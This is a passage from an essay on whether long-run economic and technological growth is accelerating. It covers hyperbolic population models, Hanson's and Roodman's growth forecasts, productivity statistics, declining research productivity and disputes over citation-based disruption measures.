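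The growth rate had fallen below the formula's long before population itself did. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Open Philanthropy. In the 1980s the formula required average growth of 2.4% a year, but the actual average was 1.8%, according to Kremer's figures. Population stayed ahead of the formula for a while only because it had started the decade ahead. Umpleby's 1987 paper "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in *Papers on World Population*) was right about the level, but a comparison of growth rates would already have shown the trend failing. In October 2026, five weeks before the formula's doomsday date, the UN's figures put population growth at a little over 0.8% a year.

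### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues had no economic theory. Kremer supplied one in 1993, in three steps:

1. Technology limits population. When better farming makes people richer, more of their children survive, until there are so many people that income falls back to its old level.
2. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention costs no more if a million people use it than if ten do. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people.
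3. Since population keeps pace with technology, the growth rate of population is also proportional to the number of people.

In symbols, output is A·p^α, where A is technology, p is population and the amount of land is fixed. If g is research productivity per person, the growth rate of population is

(1/p)·dp/dt = g·p/(1 − α).

With α at two thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

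Later work supports the first step. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), Ashraf and Galor compared countries before 1500 and found that better land and earlier farming had led to denser populations but had no clear effect on income per person.

Kremer tested his equation on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. He found that each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year, and that growth would be close to zero at a population of zero. For 1800, when there were 900 million people, this predicts growth of 0.47% a year, compared with a recorded rate of 0.58% over the next 50 years. Three other sets of estimates gave similar results, as did separate figures for Europe, China and India.

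This does not prove that people caused the acceleration. Kremer acknowledged that adding an exponential function of the date could eliminate population's explanatory power in some versions of the regression. Any other variable that had risen ever faster might do the same.

He therefore looked for places with different populations at the same date. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. If larger populations invent more, the regions with the most land should have been the most advanced when Europeans reconnected them.

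| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out. Kremer calculated that if population made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24.

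That is suggestive, but four regions are too few to rule out other explanations. For example, the Old World also had most of the large animals that people could tame. The model also fits the order of the regions better than it fits their densities. To match the Old World's density by 1500, Kremer had to assume that population raised growth about six times as strongly as in his worldwide regression. Even then, the model predicted only about a sixth of the actual density in the Americas.

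Kremer's simple model assumes that φ is 1, but he also let it vary, using the equation given earlier for ideas, dx/dt = c·L^λ·x^φ, and counting the whole population as researchers. From the long-run record and modern growth of 2% a year in technology and 1% in population, he estimated λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4. With φ that low, a fixed population's technology would have grown by a smaller percentage each year. Growth sped up because the population kept rising. So even if population did grow hyperbolically for thousands of years, that doesn't show that ideas alone produce runaway growth.

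Kremer argued that φ can't be above 1. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century. If φ were above 1, growth should have risen by even more in the twentieth, but it did not.

The model can also explain why the acceleration stopped. As technology improves faster, population eventually can't keep up, so people get richer. Beyond a certain income they have fewer children, and the supply of inventors no longer grows with technology. Kremer wrote this 25 years after population growth had peaked, so it was not a prediction, but economists had independent evidence for it from studies linking high incomes to low fertility.

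*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) keeps this loop and adds institutions. In the paper's simulations, the most important factor in the move to modern growth was an increase in the share of output that went to inventors. If this is right, institutional change caused much of the acceleration, and population alone would have produced it much later.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised until the end of 2000, Hanson (1998) proposed instead that the economy had grown exponentially for long periods, with a few jumps to much faster rates. A new way of growing begins in a small part of the economy, outgrows the rest, and sets the pace once it is large enough. Farming, for example, spread among hunters for thousands of years before it dominated.

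He worked with output instead of population, using a series by DeLong (1998). DeLong relied on Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person, which begin in 1820. For earlier dates, DeLong inferred income from the speed of population growth, using a relation that, according to Hanson (2000), appears valid for the low incomes of roughly 1850 to 1950. The ancient output figures are therefore derived mostly from population figures and can't independently confirm the pattern in them.

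Hanson's preferred fit, from May 2000, has three modes. For comparison with a still earlier period, he used the size of the largest animal brains, which had doubled about every 34 million years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 150 times (compared with brains) | 480 |
| Farming | 909 years | 250 times | 190 |
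| Industry | 6.3 years | 140 times | at least 590 |

In 2000, the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years. Hanson explained the difference by saying that the shift to industry was still under way and industry would overtake the older part of the economy in 2020.

If the next mode is again 140 to 250 times faster, the economy will double every one to two weeks. Hanson admitted that this sounded fantastic, but a hunter would have found farming's growth rate just as hard to believe.

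In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to the Extropians' list in June 1998, Hanson (1998) said that the next mode might arrive within about 50 years and have a doubling time of between one month and four years. By May 2000 he preferred a much shorter doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of his final version, he gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years", but says that the evidence suggests this only weakly.

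His description of the industrial revolution had changed since June 1998. The May 2000 paper also contains a fit with four modes, in which a mode with a doubling time of 58 years comes between farming and an industrial mode that doubles every 15 years. That last jump is only about fourfold, and another of the same size would lead to a doubling time of four years, while a larger one would lead to a few weeks. This range is close to the one he gave in June 1998. The preferred fit leaves out the 58-year mode, so every jump is large, and it starts the next jump from 6.3 years instead of 15. The two fits have average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, which are too close to favor either fit clearly, but the four-mode fit allows a next doubling time 100 times longer than the preferred fit does.

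Even if the preferred fit is correct, two jumps provide very little evidence about a third. If the sizes of the jumps follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the jumps to farming and industry give a 95% range for the next doubling time of about an hour and a half to seven years. Adding the earlier jump, from animal brain growth to human hunting, narrows the range to between half a week and seven weeks. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier form of economic growth, and Hanson wrote that the two were not directly comparable.

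The date of the next jump is even less certain. Hanson's method put it in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on what he assumed the growth modes have in common. The first two dates had already passed when he published them.

Hanson did test his fits by forecasting data he had held back. Using figures up to 1900, the four-mode fit predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the preferred fit predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred fit has done worse since then. It implies growth of nearly 6% a year in 2020, when industry overtakes the older economy and growth should be halfway between the rates of the two modes. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year.

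### Roodman's random histories

Kremer's and Hanson's models left out most of the effects of chance, and Roodman designed his 2020 model to include them. The data in his account for Open Philanthropy begin in 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, and end in 2019, when world output was $74 trillion.

The model allows the growth rate to depend on the size of the economy. Roodman estimated that the growth rate rises with output to the power of about 0.55, so it increases by about 46% each time output doubles. In the earlier notation, φ is about 1.55, which is high enough to produce infinite output at a finite date.

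He then ran the model thousands of times to produce alternative histories. In runs that started in 10,000 BC, some economies exploded by 3000 BC and others still had not by AD 5000. The median explosion date was 1527. In runs that started from the actual output of 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance of no explosion was negligible.

That range includes bad luck and errors in fitting the model, but not the chance that the model is wrong. Other hyperbolic fits show how much the choice of model matters. Hanson's best hyperbola reached infinity in 2004, while *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) gives 2052, give or take ten years.

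Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to each date and forecasting the next figure. If the model were right, the actual figures should have been spread evenly across the percentiles of its forecasts. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the industrial revolution was more abrupt than the model predicted. All four figures since 1990 were low in the forecast range. According to Roodman, recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

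The smooth curve through his data reaches $500 trillion in 2037. The world economy would have to grow by 11% a year from 2019 to reach that level, but it has grown by about 3% a year since then.

Roodman wanted to know why a curve that fits the past so well should lead to infinite output, which is impossible. He found that ordinary growth models do the same once technology depends on investment. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it invests enough to double all four, output quadruples, because the economy uses twice the inputs with technology twice as good. In the next generation, it invests four times as much, which triples the inputs and the technology and raises output ninefold, to 36. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concluded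 that the human economy is unstable and might shoot up or crash.

### How good are the ancient figures?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) questioned whether the data could support any of these curves. He accepted that growth had sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He thought a single transition from slow to fast growth fitted the evidence at least as well.

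He objected mainly to the early figures. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all went back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Scholars have Roman and Chinese censuses for some later dates, but for most of the world they have had to guess.

An error in a single population estimate can determine whether growth appears to speed up or slow down. In Kremer's table, population grows from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The average doubling time falls from about 1,850 years in the first period to 1,130 in the second, so growth appears to speed up. If the population in the year 1 was instead 255 million, the doubling time rises from about 1,670 years to 2,030, and growth slows down. An error of that size is quite possible. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million for the year 1 and differed from its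 data by only 7% on average, so the estimates available in 1960 must have been well below 170 million.

Garfinkel also examined archaeological estimates based on radiocarbon dates, which researchers use as a rough guide to how many people lived in a region. These estimates conflicted at least weakly with a smooth acceleration, since the population of some regions grew rapidly for a while and then stopped growing. He added that Kremer's model probably exaggerates the role of invention. Early farmers also increased output by clearing land and spreading crops others had already developed.

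Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too poor to use, but thought this left the question open rather than favouring Garfinkel's answer. The figures after 1500 are better, and they show growth speeding up over centuries, a pattern that three separate exponentials fit badly. Hanson's description also has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years would naturally look untidy, and that maize and potatoes from the Americas had separately increased population during that time.

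Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to size, as Kremer claimed. Any rise with size is enough to reach infinity eventually. When Garfinkel let the strength of the link vary, using population figures up to 1700, he estimated it at between −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but allows both steady growth and a moderate acceleration. The data are too poor to distinguish the two, and Garfinkel himself had said that researchers know very little about growth before modern times.

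Karnofsky (2021), in *A note on historical economic growth*, thought the dispute mattered less for the future than it seemed. If history consists of separate growth modes, there might be another one, and Hanson's version of that idea leads to growth as dramatic as Roodman's. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks growth can never jump again. But Garfinkel's view doesn't require a regular series of jumps, and if only one transition is well documented, nobody can estimate from it how often transitions happen.

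### Growth since about 1970

Better data exist for recent decades, and they show a slowdown. *Hyperbolic growth* (Christiano, 2017) lists how long world output took to double. The doubling that ended in 1765 took 200 years, and the one that ended in 1900 took 40. The fastest took 15 years and ended in 1975. The next took 20, and the one after that was taking longer still. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which is based on the same family of estimates, also found that growth rates had risen roughly in line with the size of the economy but had lagged far behind that trend for the past half-century.

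Christiano thought that acceleration would probably resume, since history contains other slow periods. A reader replied that this one was different because, apart from brief fluctuations, three doublings of the world economy had always brought faster growth before. This time, growth fell from about 6% in 1965 to about 3.5% three doublings later. The reader suspected that the highest growth rates in history might already have passed. The comparison starts from an unusually good period, when Europe and Japan were still catching up with the United States, but the slowdown has now lasted about 50 years.

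*1960*, a 2019 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, popularised the idea that the Singularity would have arrived in the early twenty-first century if the long-run growth trend had not broken.

Kremer's model explains the break best because, in it, richer parents have fewer children. Garfinkel's single transition also fits, since growth levels off once it is over. Hanson's four-mode fit, with its 15-year doubling time, is roughly right, but his preferred version predicted that growth would rise. Roodman's model does not explain the break, and he was unsure whether the slowdown is permanent or a pause of a century or so.

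Between the late 1960s and the late 2010s, population growth fell by about 1 percentage point and output growth by about 2.5, so most of the slowdown was in output per person. Slower population growth may eventually reduce growth in output per person too. With Kremer's values for λ and φ, technology grows in the long run at twice the rate of population. At the present rate of population growth, that would be a little under 2% a year, and the UN expects population to stop growing in the 2080s.

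## Productivity, research effort and counts of inventions

To find out whether technology caused the slowdown in output per person, economists look at productivity, which compares what an economy produces with the work and equipment it uses. They have studied the United States most closely because its records are long and its technology has usually been among the most advanced.

### What productivity statistics measure

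Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour of work. It rises when workers get better tools or more of the same tools. Total factor productivity leaves out the effect of having more tools. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, hours by 1% and capital by 4%, and that 65% of income goes to labour and 35% to capital. The extra labour accounts for 0.65 percentage points of growth and the extra capital for 1.4. The remaining 0.95 points are growth in total factor productivity.

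This remainder is the broadest measure of technical progress that economists have, but it includes everything else they failed to measure. It falls when factories stand idle in recessions and rises when workers move from badly run firms to well-run ones, even if technology hasn't changed. It also depends on how well statisticians value quality. If this year's phone costs the same as last year's and takes better pictures, measured output rises only if they put a price on the improvement, and a free map on the phone barely counts. An invention also adds nothing to productivity until people use it, so the figures can lag decades behind the invention.

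### The revival of the late 1990s

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow, who had helped to invent growth accounting, remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. From 1973 to 1995, American output per hour grew only about half as fast as in the 25 years after the Second World War. Its growth rate doubled after 1995, while the Extropians were arguing about the Singularity.

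In a 2000 paper, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that growth in output per hour had risen by about 1 percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. They attributed about two thirds of the increase to information technology. Most of that contribution came from firms buying more computers, software and communications equipment, and the rest from faster progress in making computers and chips.

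Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thought the revival in productivity growth was much narrower. He found that growth was about 1.3 percentage points faster in 1995–1999 than in the previous two decades, but attributed roughly 0.5 points of that to an economic boom that could not last. He traced the rest entirely to factories making durable goods, above all computers, and found no revival in the underlying trend in the other 88% of the private economy.

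Each side was partly right. Productivity kept growing fast through the recession of 2001, and it also rose in retail and wholesale trade, which counts against Gordon's view that the gains were confined to a small part of the economy and largely due to the boom. But productivity growth fell below 2% a year after about 2004, even though computers kept getting cheaper. The table gives approximate productivity growth rates for American businesses outside farming.

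| Period | Growth in output per hour | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% a year | 25 years |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% a year | 47 years |
| 1995–2004 | 3% a year | 23 years |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% a year | 47 years |
| End of 2019 to September 2026 | 2.2% a year | 32 years |

A comparison of productivity growth rates made in 2000 would have shown a real acceleration. By the end of the nine-year revival, output per hour was about 14% higher than it would have been at the old growth rate, and growth then returned to roughly that rate. This resembles Hanson's 1998 argument that faster calculation raises the level of output once but does not permanently raise its growth rate.

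### Gordon's peak century

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon argued that the century from 1870 to 1970 was exceptional. Electricity, running water, cars, telephones and modern medicine changed nearly every part of daily life, and most of these changes, such as replacing a city's horses with motor vehicles, could happen only once. He thought progress since 1970 had been fast mainly in entertainment, communication and computing.

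The inventions took decades to raise productivity growth. By Gordon's estimates, total factor productivity grew by about 0.5% a year from 1890 to 1920 and 1.9% from 1920 to 1970. Growth then slowed to 0.6% a year up to 1994, recovered to 1.0% in the following decade and fell to 0.4% from 2004 to 2014. This rise and fall over 120 years is strong evidence against the idea that technology in general has sped up continuously. Gordon's reasoning about one-off changes is a weaker basis for forecasts, because nobody in 1870 could have listed the inventions that would drive growth over the next century.

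The main objection is that official figures undercount free goods and improvements in quality. In one set of surveys by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the typical American wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. People pay nothing for search engines, so almost none of that value appears in measured output.

But undercounting can explain the slowdown only if it grew. Statisticians also missed most of the benefit of running water and antibiotics, which people would presumably want far more than $17,500 to give up. The economist Chad Syverson calculated that if undercounting had lowered measured growth by about 1.5 points a year for the 11 years after 2004, enough to explain the slowdown, output in 2015 should have been about 17%, or roughly $3 trillion, higher than reported. He found that existing estimates of the internet's unmeasured benefits fell far short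 of that. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of countries, whether or not they used information technology heavily. Undercounting therefore probably makes growth look slower than it is in every period, but it doesn't account for most of the slowdown.

Gordon forecast that output per hour would rise by about 1.2% a year until 2040, but recent growth has been faster. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour has risen by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) show growth of 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, and output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

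That is an improvement, but 2.2% is still below the rates of the post-war decades and the late 1990s. The estimate is also sensitive to revisions. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its figure for the period since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% after lowering its estimate of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and adding a new quarter of data. The statistics so far are consistent with either a lasting acceleration or another temporary revival.

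### The effort behind steady progress

Hanson suspected in 1998 that the number of people designing computers had grown without shortening the doubling time of chips, and asked whether anyone had figures. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, supplied them for chips and for several other fields. They measured research productivity in three steps:

1. They took the percentage growth rate of something that research improves, such as the number of transistors on a chip.
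2. They divided spending on research by the average earnings of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have hired, which they called research effort.
3. They divided the growth rate by research effort.

The second step uses earnings because researchers' pay rises as a country gets richer. If the calculation adjusted only for consumer prices, a laboratory that employed the same 100 people for 50 years would appear to be making more and more research effort.

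For Moore's law, the calculation is simple. Transistor counts doubled every two years, which is growth of 35% a year if it compounds continuously (or 41% if it compounds once a year). Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If effort in 1971 counts as 1, then

research productivity in 1971 = 35%/1 = 35%

research productivity in 2014 = 35%/18 = 1.9%

average yearly decline = ln(18)/43 ≈ 6.7%.

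Research productivity halved about every ten years. If researchers in 2014 had been as productive as those of 1971, transistor counts would have grown 18 times as fast, doubling every 40 days.

The size of the decline depends on which companies' spending counts as chip research. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions covering the whole industry and found declines between 8-fold and 26-fold. Missing records of early research would exaggerate the decline, so they included firms that are no longer prominent, such as Fairchild. They kept the 18-fold figure when the *American Economic Review* published the study in 2020.

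The other fields follow a similar pattern. The last column of the table converts their estimates into the exponent φ from the earlier equation for ideas, assuming that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. Without more researchers, growth keeps accelerating only if φ is above 1.

| Field | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by | φ |
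|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23 | 41 | −2.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 0.8 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5.3 | 12 | −3.5 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7.3 | 5.8 | −2.8 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2.0 | 3.8 | −2.7 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 1.7 | 0.6 (it rose) | 1.9 |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 | not comparable |

Cotton is the one exception, and its φ of 1.9 would mean runaway growth. But research on cotton barely increased, so the estimate rests on little evidence. The crop figures also include research on protecting plants from pests and weeds, and counting only research on seeds reduces cotton's φ to −1.5.

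For disease, Bloom and colleagues measured benefits by years of life saved and effort by the number of published clinical trials. Each cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Research productivity had risen in the decade before 1985, so research does not always get harder from the start. For publicly traded companies, they used sales growth and similar measures as a rough guide to new ideas, and found that research productivity had fallen in more than 85% of their sample.

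The values of φ come from comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast its research productivity fell. Transistor counts grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7%, so each 1% improvement made the next about 0.2% harder, which gives φ = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In the whole economy, technology grew by about 1.5% a year and research productivity fell by about 5%, so each 1% improvement made the next 3.4% harder. Research productivity fell faster for chips because they advanced so far, but chips were much easier to keep improving than technology in the economy as a whole.

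These estimates support Hanson's 1998 objection that design gets harder as engineers use up the easy improvements. The estimate for chips already includes any help engineers got from using ever better computers to design them, and φ was still below 1. But it was close enough that a moderately stronger feedback, such as machines taking over much of the design work, might push it above 1. For the economy as a whole, φ is so far below 1 that faster research alone seems very unlikely to cause a runaway. The economy-wide estimate is less reliable, because total factor productivity misses many benefits of research and American firms also use ideas from abroad.

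### How growing effort keeps growth steady

The same figures show how progress can look effortless on a chart. If research gets harder at a constant rate and effort grows just fast enough to compensate, progress follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For chips, effort grew by 6.8% a year, and dividing that by 0.2 gives growth of about 35% a year.

In this model, if research effort had stopped growing in 2014, the growth rate of transistor counts would have fallen gradually, halving after 14 years, so that each doubling took four years instead of two. The growth rate of technology in the whole economy would have halved in about 20 years. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to avoid this slowdown.

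In Kurzweil's small model of computing, the growth rate rises with spending. Spending on chip research rose enormously, but transistor counts did not grow any faster, because the extra effort only made up for the increasing difficulty.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant percentage growth per researcher as the benchmark. A researcher in 2014 added about 165,000 times as many transistors to each chip every year as a researcher in 1971. Whether ideas are getting "harder to find" therefore depends on how people count them. But a Singularity argument based on shrinking doubling times is about percentage growth, so percentage growth is the right benchmark for it.

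Other economists doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that a given amount of research produced more patents over time. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this link stayed fairly steady, but the part of growth that patents did not explain declined. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, similarly found that the returns to research in manufacturing rose between 1976 and 2018. It suggests that new products now make older research obsolete sooner, so firms have to innovate faster to stay ahead of rivals.

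Companies may file more patents for strategic reasons, so more patents per dollar need not mean more ideas. The steady link between patents and productivity is some evidence that patents still reflect useful ideas. If Fort and colleagues are right, the difficulty is in profiting from ideas rather than having them. This is close to Hanson's view in 1998 that people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice. Either way, research productivity measures how much effort progress takes. Technology can advance at the same speed while requiring more research effort, as chips did for four decades.

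### New drugs per dollar

Drug research shows the same rise in cost more starkly. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues calculated how many new drugs American regulators had approved for each billion dollars the industry spent on research, adjusted for inflation. The number had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in total. They called this "Eroom's law", from "Moore" spelled backwards.

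They suggested several causes. A new drug has to improve on all the good old ones, many of which are now cheap, so each success makes the next harder. Regulators demand more evidence after each safety scandal. Companies had also grown used to adding staff and money, and relied too much on testing huge numbers of chemicals against single molecules. Only the first cause makes useful drugs harder to find in the sense that applies to chips. Tighter rules raise the cost of a drug even if discovery is as easy as before.

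The decline in new drugs per dollar of research stopped around 2010. Bloom and colleagues found that approvals per effective researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, but by 2014 had recovered to a level 5-fold below that of 1970. Approvals averaged about 24 a year in the 2000s and about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024. In 2020 Scannell and several co-authors reported that drugs per dollar had risen modestly since 2010, and attributed much of the rise to better knowledge of which genes cause a disease. Companies had also turned to rare diseases and cancers, where trials can be smaller and regulators more flexible. A count of approvals treats a drug for a few hundred patients the same as one for millions, so it is a poor measure of how fast medicine is improving.

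### Counting inventions per person

In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, argued that the rate of innovation per person had peaked in 1873. He took more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology, counted them by decade and divided by world population. By his count, the world in 2005 produced about seven important developments a year for every billion people, the same as in 1600. American patents per person had peaked in about 1915. He expected the worldwide rate of innovation to drop to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

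Kurzweil dismissed the list as arbitrary. The futurist John Smart answered that innovation increasingly happens inside machines and software, where historians do not notice it. Both objections have merit. Historians may also need decades to recognise which recent inventions mattered, so any such list would include fewer of them. Kurzweil's own milestone charts have the opposite bias, so lists of events can support either a speed-up or a slowdown, depending on who compiles them and how.

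Dividing by population matters even more. World population grew nearly fivefold between 1873 and 2005, so the number of inventions per person could fall by three quarters while the number per year still rose. Huebner's figure is a crude measure of research productivity in which everyone on Earth counts as a researcher. A fall in it doesn't show that technology was advancing more slowly.

In a 2021 study of American patents since 1840, Bryan Kelly and three colleagues used the wording of patents to identify breakthroughs, rather than relying on historians. They compared each patent's wording with that of patents from the years before and after it. A patent scores highly if it resembles later patents more than earlier ones, which suggests that it introduced something new that others then built on. They counted the highest-scoring patents as breakthroughs.

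The breakthroughs came in three waves, driven by electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computing and communications after 1980. This is better evidence about the pace of invention than Huebner's list, because the same rule applies to every period. It supports neither the decline since 1873 that he describes nor a steady acceleration. But the measure omits unpatented inventions, including much software, and the newest inventions can't be scored until later patents exist for comparison.

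### Is science becoming less disruptive?

The best-known recent claim of a slowdown comes from citations. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scientific papers and patents had become far less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. They used the CD index, which classifies later papers by what they cite:

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper in question but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, the paper scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4. A score of 1 means that all of these later papers cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 means that they all cite both.

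Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are zero, and the score is 1 as soon as anyone cites it. The paper in the example would rise from 0.4 to 1. About 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents in the original study had a score of exactly 1, and a bug in the plotting software had left them out of the study's histograms. Holst and colleagues checked 100 of these papers and 100 of these patents that had no listed references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. As records improved, fewer papers and patents got a false score of 1, so the average fell. Without the works that scored 1, the decline nearly vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

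A small number of errors can matter this much because most scores are close to zero. Papers with a score of 1 make up only 4.3% of the total, but they add 0.043 to an average of about 0.04.

The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk, argued in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the critics had used a worse database. A fifth of its entries were not research, including obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. The critics had checked a hundred papers by hand. The original database contained 48 of these and had the correct references for 45, and the original study had excluded the other three. Some important works, such as Dennis Gabor's paper on holography, really do cite nothing. Even when Park and colleagues removed every paper without references, the typical paper fell by about 15 percentile points in disruptiveness between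 1945 and 2010.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. In their title, the critics now claimed only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline, though their university in Brussels still maintained that almost all of it disappears after correction (VUB, 2026). The reply makes a fairly convincing case that the index fell for papers, but the critics have a stronger case on patents, because they checked the same patent database used in the original study. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) describes another re-analysis, which restored missing patent citations and found rising disruption in several fields linked to computing.

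Changes in citation habits can also lower the index, even if the data contain no errors. As researchers publish more papers with longer reference lists, more papers will cite a given paper's references by chance. If R rises from 2 to 12 in the example above, the score falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although the paper's own citations are unchanged. After adjusting for this, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) found that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*.

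Even a real decline in average disruptiveness would not mean that breakthroughs had become rarer. The 2023 study found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year stayed roughly constant, and INSEAD, Park's business school, describes them as a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature. If 1,000 such papers appear every year while the annual total grows from 10,000 to 100,000, their share falls from 10% to 1%.

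## Speed of adoption and the feeling that life is accelerating

In 1993 Vinge described the ever faster spread of ideas as a symptom of the approaching Singularity. He recalled that when he began writing, he could easily come up with ideas that took decades to enter the general culture, but now the delay seemed to be about eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age, though he saw the same effect in others. Either explanation fits his experience, because less original ideas would also become commonplace sooner.

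Research on texts gives his impression some support. In 2011 Jean-Baptiste Michel and colleagues searched millions of digitised books for the names of 147 inventions. Inventions from 1800 to 1840 took about 66 years to reach a quarter of their peak in mentions, and those from 1880 to 1920 took about 27. In 2019 Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reported that popular Twitter hashtags stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 but only 11.9 hours in 2016. They found no such change in scientific papers or on Wikipedia. The hashtag data show that people moved on to new topics sooner, not that they accepted radical ideas sooner.

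The American writer Alvin Toffler had made the feeling famous in *Future Shock* (1970), whose title was his term for the stress people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. He cited a study of household appliances. Those that reached American shops before 1920 took an average of 34 years to reach peak production, while those that arrived from 1939 to 1959 took only eight. The comparison was bound to make newer products look faster, because a book published in 1970 could not have recorded a 34-year rise for any appliance in the second group. Even one introduced in 1939 would not have peaked until 1973.

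The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa later separated three kinds of acceleration:

- technical acceleration, in which transport, communication and production get faster;
- the acceleration of social change, in which jobs, habits and knowledge go out of date sooner;
- the acceleration of the pace of life, in which people fit more activities into each day.

Rosa argued that faster technology speeds up the pace of life when the extra things people do take more time than the technology saves. Without that extra activity, it should free time and slow the pace of life. Someone who writes ten letters a day at ten minutes each spends 100 minutes on them. Writing 40 e-mails at five minutes each takes 200 minutes. Adoption speeds mainly measure the acceleration of social change.

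### The adoption charts of the 1990s

In his 1998 commentary on Vinge, Sandberg included a graph from *Forbes* in which newer technologies spread through society faster than older ones. He used it to argue that differences in access to technology would shrink, not that invention was speeding up. *Diffusion of new technologies*, a 2011 blog post, describes a 1997 *Forbes* article called "The Silent Boom", which argued that the number of people using a technology is more informative than its cost. The post itself stresses how much delays in diffusion vary between technologies.

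Cox and Alm (1996) had also predicted a "silent boom" in *The Economy at Light Speed*, an essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They counted the years each product took to reach a quarter of Americans.

| Product | Starting year | Years to reach a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1873 | 46 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 |
| Car | 1886 | 55 |
| Aeroplane | 1903 | 64 |
| Radio | 1906 | 22 |
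| Television | 1926 | 26 |
| Video recorder | 1952 | 34 |
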